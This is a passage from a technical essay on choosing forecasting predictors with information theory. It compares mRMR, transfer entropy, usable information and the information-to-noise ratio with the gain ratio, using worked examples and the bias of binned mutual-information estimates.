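The obvious remedy is to choose predictors one at a time, adding whichever has the largest conditional mutual information given those already chosen. Brown, Pocock and colleagues (2012), in *Conditional Likelihood Maximisation*, prove that each step gives the largest possible improvement in log loss from a single addition. But each added predictor multiplies the number of combinations of values, which soon leaves too little data to estimate the conditional mutual information. Eight predictors with two values each, plus a target with two values, have 512 combinations, so the 1,200 days in Xu and Zhao's gold-price forecasts would average just over two days per combination.

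Researchers have therefore proposed many shortcuts that look only at pairs of variables. The best known is the minimum-redundancy maximum-relevance rule, or mRMR, which Peng and colleagues published in 2005. It scores a candidate X, given a set S of predictors already chosen, as

I(X;Y) − (average of I(X;Xj) over the predictors Xj in S).

This rule correctly rejects the duplicate barometer, but it makes mistakes when two predictors overlap in something other than the target. Suppose strong demand and a promotion each add one crate to a shop's weekly sales, and each occurs in half of all weeks, independently of the other. Strong demand carries over to the next week, and the owner wants to forecast next week's demand. This week's sales provide half a bit, because no extra crates means weak demand, two mean strong demand, and one could mean either. The promotion is unrelated to demand, but knowing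 whether there was one settles the cases with one extra crate.

| Already chosen | Candidate | Candidate's own information (bits) | Overlap with the chosen predictor | mRMR score | What the candidate adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First barometer | Identical barometer | 0.091 | 1.000 | −0.909 | 0 |
| This week's sales | Promotion | 0 | 0.500 | −0.500 | 0.500 |
| Season | Wind direction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
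| Any of these | Coin toss | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The owner who follows mRMR would rather add a coin toss than the promotion. The exact score is

I(X;Y|S) = I(X;Y) − I(X;S) + I(X;S|Y),

and mRMR leaves out the last term, which for the promotion is a full bit. As Brown and colleagues put it, correlated predictors can be useful if the correlation within each class of outcome is stronger than the overall correlation. Peng and colleagues had claimed that their rule was equivalent to the exact score, and Brown and colleagues show that this is wrong. The two agree only under strong assumptions about how the predictors depend on each other.

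The joint mutual information rule keeps the missing term, again averaged over pairs. It did best in Brown and colleagues' experiments when they weighed accuracy, stability and small-sample performance together. With one predictor already chosen, it gives the exact answer for every row of the table. But it can't detect patterns that need three or more predictors at once. Like any rule that adds predictors one at a time, it also can't identify wind or season as a useful first choice, because both score zero at the first step. Starting with the full set and removing predictors avoids this problem, since removing either wind or season would lose a whole bit, but it requires estimates for the full set.

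### What a predictor adds to the target's own past

Someone who forecasts a time series normally has its past values, and a predictor is worth adding only if it improves on those. Thomas Schreiber introduced transfer entropy in 2000 to measure the improvement. With one past value of each series it is

T = I(Y(t+1); X(t) | Y(t)),

which *Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning* (2025) describes as a conditional mutual information rather than an entropy proper.

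In *Measuring Information Transfer*, Schreiber simulated a row of 100 cells in which each cell's next value depends partly on its neighbour to one side. At one strength of this influence, all the cells settled into alternating between two states. Each cell then shared one bit of mutual information with its neighbour, but the transfer entropy was zero because the cell's own last state already determined its next one. Many economic and weather series have a milder version of this problem. Ice cream sales and air temperature both vary with the season, so last July's sales may predict this July's temperature well without improving a forecast that already uses last July's temperature.

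When the cells followed a different rule and the influence was weak, the neighbour's state shared no information with the cell's next state, but the transfer entropy was positive. The neighbour's state helped predict the next state only in combination with the cell's own state, a weaker form of the wind-and-season pattern. So conditioning on the past can reveal a predictor as well as rule one out.

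Whether a predictor's information counts as new also depends on how much of the target's past the forecaster conditions on. In Catt's monthly series with a strong year-to-year link, a forecaster who conditions only on the latest month would find a lot of new information in a predictor that only repeats the target's value from the same month last year.

Economists had a related test long before. In Granger causality, one regresses the target on its own past, repeats the regression with the predictor's past added, and takes the logarithm of the ratio of the two residual variances. Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009), in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, prove that for jointly normal series this equals exactly twice the transfer entropy in nats:

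ln(error variance without X / error variance with X) = 2T.

For normally distributed series, a transfer entropy of 0.05 nats therefore means the predictor lowers the root mean squared error by about 5%. The regression is also the better tool for these series, because statisticians know how its result varies from sample to sample and can test it for significance. Barnett and colleagues knew of no equally general result for transfer entropy. When series are not normal, transfer entropy can pick up non-linear links that the regression misses.

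Neither measure establishes that X causes Y, since both series may respond to something else. *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy* (2014) shows that in branching networks transfer entropy indicates many links that don't exist, unless one also conditions on the other series. A forecaster can still use a predictor that is only indirectly linked to Y, but it may add nothing once a more direct one is available.

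Cattafesta, Dawson and Srivastava (2026), in *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy*, calculate how much of a genuine influence disappears in this way. They take a linear system in which X drives Y at the next step but Y doesn't affect X. Dropping X from the regression raises the error variance by a fraction

(c² × variance of X / variance of the noise) × (1 − ρ²),

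where c is the strength of the influence and ρ is the correlation between the current values of X and Y. If the first factor is 1 and ρ is 0.8, dropping X raises the error variance by 36%. With no correlation it would rise by 100%. The regression without X makes up most of the loss, because Y's current value already reflects what X has been doing.

In brain scans of ten people, divided into 80 regions, Cattafesta and colleagues found that the Granger measure was on average 39.4% below the direct response when they conditioned on the receiving region, and 73.0% below when they also conditioned on all the other regions. This is a distortion for someone studying the brain, but a forecaster wants the smaller number. They also prove that conditioning on more variables can only lower the measure, but the proof holds the strength c fixed at its full-system value. It doesn't contradict the shop example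 because, if the owner fits a new regression for each set of predictors, the promotion has no predictive value alone but a good deal when combined with the sales figures.

### Information the forecaster's models cannot use

Choosing predictors by any of these scores assumes that the predictors can be chosen first and the model later, which Brown and colleagues call the filter assumption. It fails if the model cannot express the relationship. A forecaster might correctly select both wind and season, then fit a logistic regression that gives each a separate effect on the odds of rain. The best such model forecasts a 50% chance of rain every day, so it uses none of the one bit of information available.

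Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (not the Xu and Zhao of the gold-price study), define a quantity that allows for this. Let V be a family of models, such as all logistic regressions or all neural networks of a certain design. The usable information is

I_V(X→Y) = (lowest expected log loss in V without X) − (lowest expected log loss in V with X).

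The family of forecasting models, V, must include models that ignore X, so that V-information is never negative. If V contains every possible forecasting rule, V-information equals mutual information. Unlike mutual information, V-information from X to Y can differ from V-information from Y to X, because Y may be easy to compute from X when X is hard to compute from Y.

A forecaster who cares about squared error can choose V so that usable information, in nats, equals the drop in mean squared error. This holds if every model in V issues a normal distribution with a fixed variance of ½ and a mean that is linear in X. Ranking predictors this way can reverse a ranking by mutual information, which earlier put an uneven predictor slightly ahead of a steady one even though the uneven predictor had the larger squared error. If the best forecasts of the average are linear in the predictors, the usable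 information is 99 for the steady predictor and 95.5 for the uneven one. Rescaling the target would change these figures but not the order of the predictors.

Encryption is the extreme case. Imagine an analyst who intercepts an encrypted copy of the accounts that a company will publish next month, and wants to forecast those accounts. The encrypted text determines the original, so its mutual information with the target is as high as it can be. Xu and colleagues use RSA, a cipher whose encryption key is public, and point out that with unlimited computing one could recover the text from that key alone. No realistic forecasting model can do so, and the usable information is practically zero. (The target has to be long. If the message were just "profit" or "loss" and the cipher added no randomness, the analyst could encrypt both words and see which one matched.)

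Decrypting the file would make all the information usable. This doesn't break the rule that processing data can never raise its mutual information with anything, because decryption only makes information already in the file accessible to simpler models. Ordinary data preparation does the same on a smaller scale. In the electricity example, where both cold and hot days raise demand, a logistic regression can use none of the 0.918 bits until the forecaster squares the temperature, and then it can use all of them. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, a January 2026 paper, makes the same point about linear models and highly non-linear encodings in general. A predictor with high mutual information and no usable information may therefore need a transformation or a different model, and discarding it would be a mistake.

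In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) consider observers limited by computing time rather than by a choice of model family. To such an observer, the output of a good pseudorandom number generator looks random without the key, even though a short program produced it. They split what the observer sees into time-bounded entropy, which stays unpredictable, and "epiplexity", the structure that a model can learn. In Conway's Game of Life, where simple rules update a grid of cells, the starting grid determines every later one. An observer without time to simulate each step can still learn which shapes form and how they move, and use those patterns to forecast. However, epiplexity doesn't refer to any particular target, and Finzi and colleagues stress that it does not show whether the learned structure will help with a given task, so usable information is a more direct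 measure for screening predictors of one target.

### Measuring usable information on held-out data

Nobody can search a family such as all neural networks for its best member. *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual substitute, which is to train one model without X and another with X, score both on data neither has seen, and subtract the second model's average log loss from the first's. For time series, the held-out period should come after the training period.

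The same subtraction measures how much new information a predictor adds if both models also receive the predictors the forecaster already has. In a collection of tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, Zhang and colleagues found 0.649 bits of usable information in the full text and 0.563 bits in a list of offensive words alone. Everything else in the tweets therefore added less than 0.09 bits. Zhang and colleagues treat differences below 0.01 bits as zero, because an estimate can be slightly above or below zero even when the true difference is zero.

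The information gained in a single case can be far from the average. *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, a March 2026 paper, notes that usable information for one case can be negative. In the barometer example, a forecaster who knows the true probabilities gains 0.68 bits on a rainy day after a falling reading but loses 1.32 bits on a rainy day after a steady reading. The reading makes the forecast worse on 35 days out of 100 but improves it by 0.091 bits on average, so a short test period could easily show a loss instead of a gain.

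Xu and colleagues prove a limit on the error of an estimate from independent cases. The limit shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of cases and grows with the flexibility of the models. It is loose at the sample sizes forecasters usually have. If the log probabilities stay between −5 and 5 nats, 1,200 cases guarantee accuracy only to within 0.71 nats at 90% confidence, before allowing for model flexibility. By comparison, a predictor that explains 10% of a normal target's variance provides only 0.053 nats of information. Actual errors should be much smaller when both models are scored on the same days, because most of the variation in their losses cancels.

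A poor result can also come from poor training. Wang and Dai (2026), in *From Source Reconstruction to Predictive State Preservation*, separate three sources of avoidable loss: information that never reaches the forecaster, information that the model family cannot use, and performance that the family allows but the trained model does not reach. A held-out test cannot separate the last two. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, an April 2026 paper, describes two systems with the same one bit of usable information, one of which is always right while the other is wrong half the time. Usable information describes what the best model in the family can do, and the second system was not using the information it had.

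The forecaster wanted to know which predictors were worth having before building a model, but this procedure requires two models for every candidate. The answer also holds only for the chosen family of models, whereas mutual information would apply to any. These objections matter when there are millions of possible predictor sets, as with the gold price, because some sets can do well by luck on held-out days too.

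The objection is weaker for a shorter list. A linear or logistic regression takes seconds to fit, so the usable information measured with it can serve as a first check before training a model that needs much more compute. Estimates of mutual information from real data also rest on assumptions, which are harder to see. If usable information is near zero for a simple model family, it may still be higher for a richer one, and an estimate of mutual information can help in that case.

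Andrews and Mengaldo (2026), in *When Does Text Inform?*, tested a check of this kind that takes little compute. They built a sine wave that drops at random to a flat line, and attached written notes about what would happen next. Some notes were correct, some incorrect and some irrelevant. For each kind, they estimated how much the text added to the series' recent values, using five estimators based on information theory and the gain in R² from a simple linear regression. All six measures ranked the correct notes first, and the larger models they trained afterwards also forecast best with those notes.

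The regression also ranked the incorrect notes above the irrelevant ones. About 70% of the incorrect notes stated the opposite of what happened, so a model could learn to reverse them. The wave was designed to make the text matter a great deal. On seven real datasets, where the signals were weaker, the six measures agreed less.

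## What the information-to-noise ratio rewards and penalises

Conditional and usable information both measure what a predictor can contribute, and neither counts its irrelevant variation against it. The information-to-noise ratio does. Xu and Zhao define it as

I(X;Y) / H(X|Y),

the mutual information divided by the predictor noise. For the barometer this is 0.091/0.909, or 0.10. If the observer writes a coin toss next to each reading, the ratio falls to 0.048, although the readings say as much about rain as before.

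Xu and Zhao argue that the more "invalid information" a set of predictors contains, the more it interferes with the forecast. This is true only if the forecaster has to learn the true probabilities. Even then, the interference shrinks as data accumulate, but the ratio does not take the amount of data into account.

### The same ranking as the gain ratio

Researchers who build decision trees have long used a close relative, the gain ratio r = I(X;Y)/H(X), which divides by the predictor's whole entropy. Since H(X|Y) = H(X) − I(X;Y), dividing the top and bottom of the information-to-noise ratio by H(X) gives

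I(X;Y) / H(X|Y) = r / (1 − r).

This is the formula for converting a probability into odds. A gain ratio of 0.5 becomes 1, and one of 0.9 becomes 9. Because the right-hand side always rises with r, the two ratios rank discrete predictors identically, and forty years of experience with the gain ratio apply to both.

Dividing mutual information, I, by H(Y|X) instead would rank predictors in the same order as mutual information alone. That ratio equals I/(H(Y) − I), and H(Y) is the same for every predictor of one target, so the ratio rises whenever I does. If the information-to-noise ratio ranks two predictors differently from mutual information, the difference must therefore come from the predictors' own entropies.

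A third ratio, I(X;Y)/H(Y), gives the share of the target's uncertainty that the predictor removes. It also ranks predictors of a single target in the same order as mutual information, but it can help to compare different targets. The insurer's perfect warning of a rare disaster provides only 0.0079 nats, but the ratio is 100% because the warning removes all the uncertainty about the disaster. Xu and Zhao call this ratio the information rate and use it to compare how predictable different markets are.

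The information-to-noise ratio can be infinite for a predictor that is not very good, because H(X|Y) is zero whenever the outcome determines the predictor, even if the predictor does not determine the outcome. Suppose a target has four equally likely values, and one predictor shows only whether the first of them will occur. It provides 0.811 of the 2 bits and has an infinite ratio. A second predictor is correct 95% of the time and otherwise gives one of the other three values at random. It provides 1.63 bits, and its ratio is about 4.5.

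### An example with a fair coin

Suppose the target is a fair coin flip and there are three predictors. A is a binary signal that is wrong 20% of the time. B is a binary signal that is wrong 10% of the time, followed by three random bits unrelated to the target. C is an alarm that sounds before 2% of flips, always before heads.

| | Mutual information (bits) | Predictor noise H(X\|Y) (bits) | Information-to-noise ratio | Uncertainty left about the target (bits) |
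|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.278 | 0.722 | 0.39 | 0.722 |
| B | 0.531 | 3.469 | 0.15 | 0.469 |
| C | 0.020 | 0.121 | 0.17 | 0.980 |

Someone who knows the true probabilities should choose B, because reading the first bit and ignoring the rest gives the lowest log loss and a wrong guess only 10% of the time. The three random bits don't make the forecast worse, but without them B's ratio would be 1.13.

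The alarm is nearly useless because 98% of the time it leaves the forecaster with a 49% chance of heads. It still scores higher than B because it hardly varies, so the ratio divides by very little noise. The ratio ranks the three A, C, B, but their order of usefulness to an ideal forecaster is B, A, C.

A and B also show that "noise" can refer to two different things. A's errors replace part of the signal and lower its mutual information with the target, so the ratio penalises them twice, in the numerator and again in the denominator. B's random bits are added alongside the signal and leave it intact. The ratio penalises them once, in the denominator, although an ideal forecaster could ignore them.

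### What irrelevant variation costs a forecaster who has to learn

Most forecasters don't know the true probabilities. Suppose one estimates them with a lookup table that has one cell for each value of the predictor and records how often heads follows each value. A needs two cells, while B needs sixteen because a forecaster who doesn't know which bits matter has to track every combination separately.

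*Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation*, to shorten its title, gives the price of learning a distribution over K outcomes from n cases. *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability* (2025) puts the lowest expected divergence that any method can guarantee, whatever the true distribution, at (K − 1)/(2n) nats, plus terms that shrink faster than 1/n. With two outcomes, a cell that has seen m cases therefore costs about 1/(2m). If k cells share n cases equally, each has n/k of them, and the cost becomes

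k / (2n) nats.

The expected log loss is this cost plus the residual target entropy, or 0.500 + 1/n nats for A and 0.325 + 8/n nats for B. The two losses are equal when 7/n is 0.175, at about 40 cases. With fewer cases, A should have the lower loss.

But 40 cases spread over sixteen cells average two and a half per cell, too few for the formula to be reliable. One can calculate the expected loss directly instead. Suppose the forecaster starts every cell with one imaginary head and one imaginary tail, so that an empty cell gives a forecast of 50%.

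| Cases to learn from | Expected log loss with A (bits) | Expected log loss with B (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| 22 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 40 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Unlimited | 0.72 | 0.47 |

By the simple formula, the crossing comes at about 22 cases. It comes at about 13 if the forecaster starts each cell with half a head and half a tail. The formula overstates B's disadvantage because it lets the penalty for a nearly empty cell grow without limit, while the penalty for a forecast of 50% is limited.

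Irrelevant variation therefore interferes when data are scarce. With 1,000 cases the interference almost disappears, but the ratio is still 0.39 for A and 0.15 for B.

Subtracting the cost would make more sense than dividing by the noise. A forecaster who ignores the predictor still has to learn one probability, at a cost of 1/(2n), so the expected gain from a learned table is roughly

I(X;Y) − (k − 1)/(2n).

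For the barometer and 100 days of notes, this is about 0.058 nats. Writing a coin toss next to each reading reduces it to about 0.048 nats, a loss of less than a fifth, but reduces the information-to-noise ratio by more than half.

How much irrelevant bits harm a forecast also depends on the model, which H(X|Y) does not reflect. A logistic regression that gives each of B's four bits a separate effect has five parameters to estimate instead of sixteen. If estimating each parameter adds about 1/(2n) to the expected loss, the regression with B overtakes the table for A at around nine cases. That figure is too small to take literally, but irrelevant bits clearly matter less when the forecaster can assume more structure.

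### A theoretical case for penalising noise

There is a more general argument for keeping H(X|Y) small. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, study neural networks that turn an input X into an internal representation Z and then predict the label Y from Z. They bound the generalisation gap, which is the expected loss on new cases minus the average loss on the training cases. For a representation chosen independently of the training data, the gap is with high probability no more than roughly

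√( (I(X;Z|Y) + 1) / n ),

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

I(X;Z|Y) measures what the representation Z retains about the input X beyond what the label Y accounts for. If Z is discrete and a fixed function of X, knowing X removes all uncertainty about Z, so I(X;Z|Y) equals H(Z|Y). A forecaster can treat all the raw data as the input and the chosen predictors as the representation. The bound then contains the same predictor noise that Xu and Zhao put in their denominator.

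This supports penalising noise when data are limited, but not in the form of a ratio. The noise term under the square root is 4.8 times as large for B as for A, which on its own makes B's bound about 2.2 times as large for any number of cases, although both bounds shrink as cases accumulate. A small gap between training and new cases doesn't guarantee a good forecast, since a predictor that contains neither information nor noise has almost no gap and no value. B can lose more accuracy than A between training and new cases and still forecast the new cases better, as it does in the coin example from about 22 cases on.

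An earlier conjecture ignored the condition about the training data, and other researchers found a counterexample in which a learned representation retained little information about the input but still overfitted badly. When the representation is learned from the training data, Kawaguchi and colleagues have to add a second term for how much the learned mapping depends on those data. Searching through millions of predictor sets for one that does well raises a similar problem.

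Kawaguchi and colleagues compare these quantities with the measured generalisation gap in trained networks. Across 540 image classifiers, the estimate of I(X;Z|Y), averaged over layers, had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the gap in loss. But I(X;Z), which includes the useful information, did equally well, so the result provides little evidence on whether to single out the noise. In a simpler task with 216 small networks, the ordinary correlation with the gap was 0.38 for I(X;Z|Y) and −0.03 for the number of parameters. They describe controlling this information as one way to limit generalisation error, but "not the only or necessary way".

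### When adding noise improves a forecast

*Benign Overfitting in Economic Forecasting via Noise Regularization* (Liao, Ma and colleagues, 2023) finds a case where pure noise helps forecasting. The target and a large number of predictors all depend on a few hidden factors, such as the general state of the economy. Each predictor contains a little of the relevant information, and no small subset contains all of it. One common American dataset has about 130 monthly predictors, and forecasters often fit their models to about 120 months of data. Least squares is most unstable when the number of predictors is close to the number of observations.

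The usual remedy is to drop the uninformative predictors. Liao and colleagues prove that, even if a forecaster identifies these perfectly, least squares and its minimum-norm version fall short of the best achievable squared error when the number of informative predictors grows in proportion to the number of observations. They recommend adding columns of random numbers until the predictors far outnumber the observations, and then using minimum-norm least squares, which picks the coefficients with the smallest sum of squares among those that fit the training data exactly.

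The random columns account for part of the fit, which shrinks the coefficients on the real predictors and makes them vary less from sample to sample. On new data, the random columns contribute little because their many small effects mostly cancel. The result resembles ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients with an explicit penalty.

For economic growth across countries, the mean squared error settled near 1.0 with the added noise, compared with 20.24 for the original 60 predictors alone. For the American equity premium (the return on shares above that of a safe investment), the method explained about 1.2% of the variance out of sample, while the competing methods did worse than a simple average. For American inflation, it had the lowest error of the methods tested.

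The random columns are independent of everything else, so they leave the mutual information unchanged. For a discrete predictor set, they would raise H(X|Y) and lower the information-to-noise ratio even as the forecast improves. The effect of irrelevant variation on a forecast therefore depends on the fitting method, which sometimes even determines whether the variation helps or hurts. These results don't justify adding irrelevant predictors in general, because the very large improvement for economic growth is relative to an extremely unstable fit, and Liao and colleagues show that adding more past values of the target does not have the same benefit.

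### The record of the gain ratio

The gain ratio arose from a practical problem with small samples. In *Induction of Decision Trees* (1986), Quinlan describes ID3, a program that learns to classify cases by testing one attribute after another. At each step it picks the attribute with the largest information gain, which is the attribute's mutual information with the class, estimated from the training cases. In a medical problem, this rule chose the patient's age, divided into nine ranges, over attributes that specialists considered more relevant.

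Quinlan explains that splitting one value of an attribute into two can never lower its estimated gain, and almost always raises it, even if the split is meaningless. At the extreme, an attribute with a different random value for every case, like a serial number, identifies each training case perfectly and gets the highest possible gain, but is worthless for new cases. Dividing the gain by the attribute's entropy lowers the score of such attributes. Quinlan's reasoning was that as little as possible of the information in an attribute should be "wasted".

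So the original purpose was to correct estimates that small samples had inflated. A serial number's mutual information with the next patient's class would be zero if it were calculated from the true probabilities, so no correction would be needed.

Quinlan also saw the opposite danger, that the ratio can favour attributes with very low entropy. His rule therefore considers only attributes whose gain is at least average and picks the one with the highest gain ratio. In his weather example, the gains are 0.246 bits for outlook (sunny, overcast or rain), 0.151 for humidity, 0.048 for wind and 0.029 for temperature. Only outlook and humidity reach the average. Dividing their gains by their entropies, 1.58 bits and 1 bit, gives ratios of 0.156 for outlook and 0.151 for humidity, which puts outlook slightly ahead.

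In the coin example, this filter would remove the alarm C, whose gain is far below the average of 0.276 bits. But it would keep A, whose gain of 0.278 bits is barely above the average, and the rule would then choose A over B. Xu and Zhao's ratio has no such filter, so a nearly constant predictor can rank first.

The gain ratio performed well in practice, but not uniformly. On a set of 551 chess positions with only yes-or-no attributes, it produced a tree of 143 nodes, while the smallest previously known tree had 175. When some attributes had many values, a method that first grouped the values into two sets gave smaller and more accurate trees but required much more computation. The gain ratio was the most accurate once Quinlan added coarser versions of the many-valued attributes.

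Harris (2001), in *Information Gain Versus Gain Ratio*, illustrates both the problem and the limits of the solution. In a survey of 1,473 married women in Indonesia, the number of children gives the most information about whether a woman uses contraception, at 0.113 bits, followed by her age at 0.045 bits and her education at 0.044. Harris then drew ten women at random and recalculated the scores.

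| | Gain, all 1,473 women (bits) | Gain, ten women (bits) | Gain ratio, ten women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of children | 0.113 | 0.571 | 0.195 |
| Age | 0.045 | 0.771 | 0.264 |
| Education | 0.044 | 0.495 | 0.268 |

The small sample inflates the score for age, because the ten women have eight different ages and most are the only one of their age. The gain ratio moves education just ahead of age but does not correct the low ranking of the number of children, which comes last of the three. A better ranking would need data on more women, whatever the formula.

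Harris argues that neither plain gain nor the gain ratio is better in general. By his rules of thumb, plain gain will do better when all the attributes are about equally informative, and the gain ratio will often do better when attributes with few values matter most.

Later work found that the gain ratio does not completely remove the original bias. *On Biases in Estimating Multi-Valued Attributes* (Kononenko, 1995) compared eleven measures and found that information gain tended to rise linearly with the number of values. The gain ratio fell with the number of values for informative attributes but rose for irrelevant ones. This is nearly the reverse of what a forecaster needs, because a screening rule should penalise irrelevant predictors more heavily as they become more complicated.

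A short calculation shows how this happens. In a sample of n cases, an irrelevant attribute with k equally common values appears to share about (k − 1)/(2n) nats with a two-valued target, purely by chance. Its entropy is ln k, so its gain ratio is about

(k − 1) / (2n ln k),

and the top grows faster than the bottom. With 100 cases this is 0.007 for two values and 0.027 for sixteen. For an informative attribute, the genuine information stays the same when one subdivides its values pointlessly, so dividing by a larger entropy mainly lowers the score. Kononenko proposed a measure based on description length, whose value falls slightly as the number of values increases.

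The gain ratio's bias towards low entropy also has measurable effects. Leroux, Boussard and Dès (2018), in *Information gain ratio correction*, point out that it tends to separate a small, nearly pure group from everything else, and that such groups may consist of exceptions or errors. They divided the gain by one plus the entropy instead, which prevents a tiny denominator from producing a large score. Accuracy improved on seven of ten datasets, stayed the same on one and fell slightly on two. The largest improvement, from 60.6% to 66.7%, was on a dataset of 345 liver patients. On a large dataset describing images of printed letters, tree depth fell from around 100 levels to around 20, though accuracy rose by only half a percentage point.

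Under Leroux and colleagues' formula, A scores 0.14, B 0.11 and C 0.02. The alarm correctly drops to last place, but B still ranks below A. No fixed formula that omits the number of cases could rank A and B correctly for both ten cases and a thousand.

Quinlan's experiments suggest that the kind of noise matters more than the amount. He replaced values in the chess data at random, which destroys information rather than adding irrelevant data. Noise of 5% in the most sensitive attribute produced an error rate of 1.3%, and the same level in all 39 attributes produced 11.9%. He also found that a tree learned from clean data could do worse on heavily corrupted cases than one learned from similarly corrupted data. A forecaster whose predictors will be unreliable in use is therefore better off training on equally unreliable data than on cleaned data.

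### Units and bins

With continuous predictors, the noise term becomes a differential entropy, h(X|Y), and the link to the gain ratio's range of 0 to 1 no longer holds. Only the denominator depends on the predictor's units. Suppose the air pressure from the opening examples, which is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 hectopascals, provides 0.05 nats of information about the target.

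| Unit of pressure | h(X\|Y) (nats) | Information-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Hectopascal | 3.67 | 1.4% |
| Kilopascal | 1.37 | 3.7% |
| Bar | −3.24 | −1.5% |

Somewhere between kilopascals and bars there is a unit that makes h(X|Y) exactly zero and the ratio infinite.

Binning the data gives an ordinary entropy and therefore a positive ratio, but the ratio then depends on the bin width. For narrow bins of width Δ, the noise is about h(X|Y) − ln Δ, which grows without limit as Δ shrinks, while the mutual information converges to its true value. The ratio therefore goes to zero for every predictor, and a more precise barometer always gets a lower ratio. For pressure, the ratio is about 1.4% when readings are rounded to the nearest hectopascal, 0.8% to the nearest tenth and 0.6% to the nearest hundredth.

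The first of these figures matches the table's figure for hectopascals because ln 1 is zero. Using differential entropy is therefore much like rounding each predictor to whole units, in whatever units the data come in. If a series varies by much less than one unit, as pressure in bars does, the comparison fails and the ratio can turn negative.

With several predictors, the unit problem can make the ratio reward a useless one. The entropies of independent predictors add up, so adding one with negative entropy lowers the total noise. Suppose the forecaster uses uniform random numbers between 0 and 0.1 as a second predictor alongside pressure in hectopascals. Their entropy is ln 0.1, or −2.30 nats, so the noise falls from 3.67 to 1.37 nats and the ratio rises from 1.4% to 3.7%.

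The information rate I(X;Y)/h(Y) has the same weakness when targets are continuous. If a predictor provides half a nat about a normal target with a standard deviation of 10 units, the rate is 13%. Recording the target in units ten times as large raises the rate to 35%. Xu and Zhao describe an ideal case in which the predictors' information equals the entropy of the target, so the forecast has no error. This holds for discrete targets, but for a continuous target it means only that h(Y|X) is zero, which is the entropy of a normal error with a standard deviation of 0.24 units. Whether an error of that size matters depends on the unit.

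### Common scales and redundant predictors

Putting all predictors on the same scale first removes the ratio's dependence on units when predictors are assessed singly, but it also removes nearly all of the reason for using the ratio.

Suppose the forecaster replaces each predictor's values by their ranks and then converts the ranks to a standard normal distribution. Every predictor now has an entropy of 1.419 nats, and the ratio is I/(1.419 − I). It rises with I, so the ranking is the same as by mutual information, as long as the noise term is positive. (It turns negative above 1.419 nats, which for jointly normal variables means a correlation above about 0.97. The very best predictors would then appear at the bottom of the list.)

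If the forecaster instead leaves the ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1, every predictor has an entropy of zero. The noise is then h(X|Y) = −I, and the ratio is −1 for every predictor that has any information. Both scales are reasonable, and the mutual information is the same on both.

The usual way to standardise predictors, dividing each by its standard deviation, does not equalise their entropies, because entropy also depends on the shape of the distribution. A uniform variable with a standard deviation of 1 has an entropy of 1.24 nats, compared with 1.42 for a normal one. If each carried 0.05 nats of information about the target, their information-to-noise ratios would be 4.2% and 3.7%, a difference due only to the shapes of their distributions.

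Putting every predictor in a set on a common scale does not remove the correlations between them, which also affect the denominator. For example, two predictors might each have a correlation of 0.5 with the target, with all three variables standardised and jointly normal.

| Correlation between the two predictors | Mutual information (nats) | h(X\|Y) (nats) | Information-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
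| 0 | 0.347 | 2.49 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 0.203 | 2.49 | 8% |
| 0.9 | 0.153 | 1.85 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 0.145 | 0.73 | 20% |
| 0.999 | 0.144 | −0.41 | −35% |

The best pair is the uncorrelated one, which explains half of the target's variance. At a correlation of 0.99, the second predictor adds almost nothing to the first and the pair explains a quarter of the variance, yet the ratio rises to 20%. When two variables nearly coincide, their joint distribution concentrates near a line, and its differential entropy falls towards minus infinity. In the ratio, this counts as a fall in noise, although the second predictor nearly duplicates the first.

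Discrete predictors do not cause this problem. A second, identical barometer changes neither the information nor the noise, so the ratio stays at 0.10. With continuous data, comparing sets of the same size doesn't avoid the problem, because one set may contain more near-duplicates. Xu and Zhao compare sets of eight price series with one another, so both the units of the series and the correlations among them can affect the result.

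## Estimating information from continuous data, and tests on simulated data

Forecasters have to estimate mutual information from a sample, and with a few hundred observations the error can be much larger than the information. A predictor that explains 1% of a normal target's variance provides 0.005 nats. If a forecaster sorts 200 observations into ten bins per variable, an unrelated predictor will appear to provide about 0.2 nats, forty times as much. Better estimators avoid most of this error on average, but single estimates still vary. Unrelated series with trends or long memory can also appear closely related.

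### Binning and invented information

The simplest estimator divides the range of each variable into bins, counts the observations in each cell of the resulting grid, and treats the shares as probabilities:

I ≈ Σ (n_ij / N) ln [ N n_ij / (n_i n_j) ].

Here N is the number of observations, n_ij is the count in column i and row j, and n_i and n_j are the column and row totals. The calculation is the same as for the barometer table, but with more cells.

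Suppose the two variables are independent and each has ten equally likely bins. With 200 observations, each of the 100 cells should contain two. By chance, about 14% of the cells will be empty and another 14% will contain four or more, and the formula counts this unevenness as dependence. The errors don't cancel, because the estimate can never be negative. With K columns and L rows, the average amount of invented information is roughly

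(K − 1)(L − 1) / (2N) nats,

which is 81/400, or 0.20 nats, in this case. (The formula holds because 2N times the estimate approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with an average of (K − 1)(L − 1).) With so few observations per cell, the exact average is a little higher, about 0.24 nats.

A forecaster could subtract the average amount of spurious information, but the amount also varies from sample to sample. Using fewer bins reduces both the average and the variation, but it also hides detail in the real relationship. The table shows all three effects for 200 observations of normal variables, with equally likely bins.

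| Bins per variable | Information left from a predictor with an R² of 1% (nats) | Average invented information (nats) | Standard deviation of the invented information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.007 |
| 5 | 0.004 | 0.040 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.203 | 0.032 |

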